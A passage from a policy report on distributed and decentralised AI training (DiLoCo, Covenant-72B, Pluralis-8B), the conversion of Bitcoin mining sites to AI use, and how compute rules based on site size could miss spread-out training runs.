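*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of these exchanges. Each group of chips starts from the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The groups average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the result. In the original experiment, eight groups did as well this way as with constant exchanges, while communicating 500 times less.

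In the example above, 500 local steps would cut the number of exchanges from 100,000 to 200. The business connection would then need about 26 hours for communication instead of a year and a half. The home connection would still need six months, but developers can also compress what they send. One recent method sends only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096 and saves the rest for later updates, which makes each message about 146 times smaller.

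These savings come with worse performance, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a centralised run to match its performance. Nobody has tested it at that scale.

DiLoCo also does not remove the need for clusters. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the ideal arrangement as one copy of the model for each group of chips in the same place, connected by fast links. DiLoCo makes it easier to spread a run over several data centres than over thousands of single machines.

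### Several campuses with one owner

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes between a hyperscaler that trains across its own distant clusters and a community that trains a model over the internet. The hyperscaler's approach is much closer to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

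Epoch AI also worked out what a 10-gigawatt training run would need if no single place could supply the power. Its hypothetical network uses 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre to join 23 American sites, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover that distance. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and communication would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The plan uses the standard method, in which the sites exchange results after every batch. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because a single campus is simpler to run.

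Newer methods could make the special fibre unnecessary. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for standard training. Each site keeps working when another fails, and sites can use different generations of chip. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found almost no loss of quality in models with up to 9 billion weights. These models are far smaller than frontier models, although the quality gap between this method and standard training narrowed as the models grew.

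A regulator who knew about every campus might still not discover that several were training the same model. A dedicated fibre line between campuses is at least a physical clue, but a gigabit or two per second of ordinary traffic between data centres leaves no such evidence.

### Training on strangers' machines

The second possibility looks more like mining. The table lists four of the largest attempts to train a model from scratch over the internet. The operation counts use a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data.

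| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at once, with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 at once | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10^22 |

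*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of this kind. Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few hobbyists own. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

They probably also had faster connections than the paper suggests. With the reported compression, each update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The timing fits if Lidin and colleagues meant 500 megabytes per second, which is about 4 gigabits per second.

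Pluralis-8B is the better test of whether ordinary machines can take part. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages, so each machine held only one, and compressed the results passing between stages about a hundredfold. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, it was 63% as efficient as a centralised run on H100s. But the model was small, and the run used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

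Training runs over the internet are still far behind the frontier. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not change that ratio much. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models makes the gap look smaller, since a frontier model trained with just under 10^26 operations took about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Performance also lags by years. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, close to the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was released in 2023.

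Covenant-72B's batch sizes and timings imply that 20 participants together performed about 8 × 10^16 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take 40 years.

### Whether volunteers could catch up

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But recent growth has been slower, as Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold a year, about the same as for frontier models, so the gap may not be closing at all.

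Epoch AI looked at two precedents to judge how far such networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's machines and sites are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI site of about a gigawatt. Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet could grow a great deal but was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

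Bitcoin shows how much money a decentralised network can attract, but it attracted that money because mining pays automatically for work that is easy to check. Contributions to training are harder to check. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator tested some of the updates on small samples of data to see whether they improved the model. To detect participants who had copied someone else's work, it also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9.

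These networks also have central points that a government could reach. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company, and one gatekeeper service admitted machines to the Pluralis-8B run. A group that wanted to hide could run its own services, but it would then have more trouble recruiting strangers.

People who want an open model can also use donated computing. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project that received computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or five times the computation used for Covenant-72B.

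### Running a finished model is easier to spread

Machines that run a finished model together send much less data than machines that train one, because they don't need to exchange gradients. For each token, Covenant-72B passes 8,192 numbers from one layer to the next, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A full exchange during training would involve 288 gigabytes in each direction. Separate copies of a model can also answer different users without communicating, much as mining machines work on separate guesses.

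BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers each load part of a model and run the whole model together over the internet. The software supports models with up to 405 billion weights and produces up to six tokens a second from a 70-billion-weight model, which is slow but usable for a chatbot. NVIDIA (2026) describes running "frontier-class" models on eight of its small DGX Spark computers.

Developers can spread the answer-generating part of reinforcement learning in a similar way. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines to help train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, they could move more of their training to scattered sites.

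Training has one advantage over running models in that it can be paused. Miners often get cheap power by agreeing to switch off when demand peaks. Axios' *AI operators could literally follow Bitcoin miners to power sources* suggested in 2024 that training could probably run on similar terms, while services that answer users would be much more sensitive to interruptions.

### What miners can reuse for AI

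Miners' attempts to enter AI show the extent to which mining and AI sites are interchangeable. In the latest Cambridge survey, only about 10% of miners had given any power to AI or similar computing, according to TheEnergyMag. Of the rest, more than 40% were definitely exploring it and 10% had definitely ruled it out. "Intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy," Neumueller said. Miners named cost as the largest obstacle.

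A mine can be a simple building cooled by fans, with machines that stop whenever power gets expensive. An AI site needs fast fibre, better cooling, reliable power and a tenant with good enough credit to satisfy lenders. Epoch AI cites a 2024 figure of $750,000 per megawatt for a mine's infrastructure, from the mining company IREN. Epoch AI's other study gives about $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity for an AI data centre, excluding chips.

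Miners can keep their power connections and land, both of which are scarce. TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* reported that seven large listed miners had announced about 15 gigawatts of power capacity in development, about 70% of what the whole Bitcoin network draws. Much of it was at an early stage and may never open. The article also noted that listed miners were dropping their monthly production and hashrate reports, so outsiders are losing a source of information just as the sites become more important.

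An average American mine of 75 megawatts could hold about 78,000 H100-equivalents once rebuilt, assuming the Abilene campus's ratio of chips to power and a PUE of 1.2. Old registers of mines are therefore useful for identifying where AI sites may appear.

The machines themselves are much harder to reuse, even the programmable graphics cards of Ethereum miners. When Ethereum replaced proof of work in 2022 with a system in which people deposit coins to help validate blocks, millions of cards lost their main use almost at once, and many miners sold theirs to gamers. Most were poorly suited to large AI models. A gaming card typically has 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80. A model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Miners had also connected their cards through slow links, because hashing needs little data.

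CoreWeave made the change earlier and more successfully. It began in 2017 as an Ethereum mining company called Atlantic Crypto, and in 2019 it began renting out graphics cards for other work. Its experience of buying, powering and running large numbers of cards carried over to AI, but the cards themselves mostly did not. CoreWeave built its present business on data-centre chips bought from Nvidia.

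### What a rule based on site size would miss

Many of the registers and proposed rules apply to individual sites above a certain size. How well they would work depends on how a developer spreads its training:

| Arrangement | Size of each site | Effect of a 1-megawatt threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | Up to a gigawatt or more | Covers the site |
| Several campuses with one owner | Hundreds of megawatts | Covers every site, but not the link between them |
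| Many small sites with one owner | Just under 1 megawatt | Misses every site |
| Strangers with one server each | About 16 kilowatts | Misses every site |

Many small sites with one owner would be the hardest case for a regulator, because the owner could choose good chips and connections and would not have to recruit anyone. A site just below the proposed American survey's 1-megawatt threshold could hold about 1,240 H100-equivalents. About 32 such sites could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days if spreading out did not reduce efficiency. With the loss of efficiency that Epoch AI's figures imply, the same run would need about 70 sites.

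Satellite analysts would probably miss such sites too. But the owner would still have to buy the equivalent of almost 90,000 H100s, so a regulator who added up each company's chips could notice what a site-by-site rule missed. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model this way.

A much lower threshold would also cover some of the volunteers. The proposed international agreement would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Most of Covenant-72B's participants would probably have had to register, since eight B200s are equivalent to about 20 H100s. The owners of single consumer cards who trained Pluralis-8B would not, but at that run's pace, it would take about 1.3 million such machines to perform 10^26 operations in 40 days.
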